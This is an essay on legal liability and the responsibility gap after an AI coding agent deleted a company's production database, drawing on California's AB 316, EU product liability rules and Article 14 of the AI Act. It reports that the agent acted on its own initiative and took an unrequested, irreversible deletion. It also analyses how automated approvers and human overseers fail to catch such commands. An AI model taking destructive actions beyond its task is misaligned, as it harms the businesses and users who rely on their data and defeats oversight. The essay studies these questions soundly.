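Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue, so a plaintiff still needs grounds such as negligence or breach of contract.

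If a car rental firm sued PocketOS for negligence in California over the business it lost that Saturday, it would have to prove that PocketOS owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the loss. It could cite the powerful token in a file the agent could read, and the lack of a recent backup outside Railway. A claim for breach of contract might be easier, depending on what PocketOS had promised its customers.

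Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". AB 316 would stop PocketOS from using that as a defence. But PocketOS could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected that a token created for managing domains could delete a database, and that Railway and Cursor share the blame. Courts will have to decide how far the foreseeability argument can go, because claiming that the agent's actions were unforeseeable is very close to claiming that it acted autonomously.

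The same restriction would apply to Cursor or Anthropic if the rental firm sued them. It probably wouldn't apply to Railway, which neither developed nor used the agent, so Railway could keep blaming the customer's "rogue" AI. AB 316 leaves the caps in place, so PocketOS could still recover no more than $1,200 from Cursor in the earlier example.

An automated approver could change how a court divides fault. If Crane had clicked "allow", Cursor could argue that he shared the blame for the deletion. If Cursor's classifier had allowed it, Cursor could not make that argument and might also have to defend the classifier's decision. Cursor could still blame PocketOS for leaving the token within the agent's reach.

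PocketOS couldn't escape responsibility by telling the rental firm that the classifier had approved the deletion, since this would only shift the blame to another AI system. But it could argue that relying on a well-tested classifier was a reasonable precaution. The rental firm might reply that Claude Code's classifier missed some overreach in Anthropic's tests, and ask what PocketOS knew about the classifier it used.

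### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

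The directive wouldn't help a European company in PocketOS's position, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not of data used for professional purposes. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude data used even partly for work. A self-employed photographer could therefore have trouble claiming for family pictures that she also used in her business.

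The directive could help private users of coding agents. Crane mentions someone who lost a dissertation and other personal files after asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. Suppose this happened to a student in France using a version of Cursor released in 2027. She would claim against Anysphere, and perhaps also against Anthropic if a defect in Claude caused the loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she may be able to claim against its importer or representative in the EU.

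She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defect would be hard for her to prove from outside the company, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

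A contract can't limit this liability, so the $100 cap wouldn't apply. But if she could restore her files from a backup at no cost, she may have no loss to claim for. Even if Yue's case had happened in Europe and involved only personal emails, it might still fail because OpenClaw is open source, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Replacing the prompt with an automated approver could strengthen the student's case. A court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault for the damage, and the company could argue that she was at fault for approving the deletion. If the company's classifier approved it, she didn't make that mistake, and the classifier's failure to stop an obviously destructive command would be evidence that the product was defective. The company could still argue that she should have kept a backup.

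### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

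An ordinary coding agent isn't a high-risk system under the Act. That category covers AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Managing a car rental database isn't a listed purpose, and the ability to delete important data doesn't make an agent high-risk. A coding agent could fall within Article 14 if someone adapted it for a listed purpose, such as controlling safety functions in an electricity network.

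The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. During 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 would therefore not have applied to a PocketOS case in Europe, because of both what the agent did and when it happened.

Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't entitle a victim to compensation. A regulator that shows the company breached its duties could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The breach could help a victim indirectly, because a court applying the new product liability rules can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.

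Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, so a company might comply by using an automated approver while a person watches and can step in. An automated approver alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the Act requires oversight by natural persons.

The requirement about automation bias is the weakest part of this, because Skitka's experiment with trained students showed that being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. A regulator would learn more by asking the company to show how often its human supervisors catch planted errors.

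### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A manufacturer can normally predict what its machine will do, and is responsible if the machine fails when someone uses it as instructed. But the maker of a learning machine doesn't write all the rules it follows, and neither the maker nor the operator can reliably predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

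The PocketOS deletion looks like an example. Nobody at Anthropic or Cursor decided that the agent should delete the volume, and Crane had asked for something else. If responsibility requires that someone chose or foresaw that particular deletion, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for their precautions even when they couldn't predict the particular harm. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argued that complex technology doesn't inevitably create a responsibility gap, because people decide how to assign responsibility for it. Developers, the organisations that deploy their systems, and users can all have duties to prevent harm.

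This seems right about PocketOS. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it did for deletions made through its website. Cursor could have blocked or escalated requests to delete data on remote servers, and Anthropic could have trained Claude more effectively to ask before making such requests. Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere. They could have seen the need for these precautions without predicting this deletion, because many public reports had already shown that agents sometimes destroy files.

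But the reply doesn't fully remove the gap. All four parties might take every reasonable precaution, and an agent might still delete something important. Then nobody would deserve blame, though the law could still make somebody pay, as it does with banks. A duty is also fair only if the person can carry it out. It makes sense to give Crane a duty to protect his tokens, but less sense to give a user a duty to check actions that her software never shows her.

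An automated approver narrows the responsibility gap in one respect, even though it removes another human decision. A company that runs a classifier can measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions, and can choose to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It can estimate how many users will lose a database, though not which ones. This gives the company some of the knowledge and control that Matthias thought manufacturers of learning machines would lack, and more of it than any individual user has.

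### When required oversight protects the maker

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He found that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person for mistakes the algorithm encouraged, which makes the overseer what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

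Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green objects only to relying on human judgement as a safeguard without testing it.

His argument applies only partly to coding agents. It concerns decisions such as whether to keep a defendant in jail, where the person affected has no say in which system the government uses. Crane chose Cursor and could have restricted its access. Some human oversight also works well enough to be worth keeping, especially if the reviewer sees few requests and understands them.

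The demand for evidence does apply here. Anthropic's testers refused so few planted commands that any company would struggle to defend a bare approval prompt as an adequate safeguard. But removing the prompt doesn't remove the legal protection that Green objected to. Even when Anthropic's own classifier approves an action that the user never sees, Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for it.
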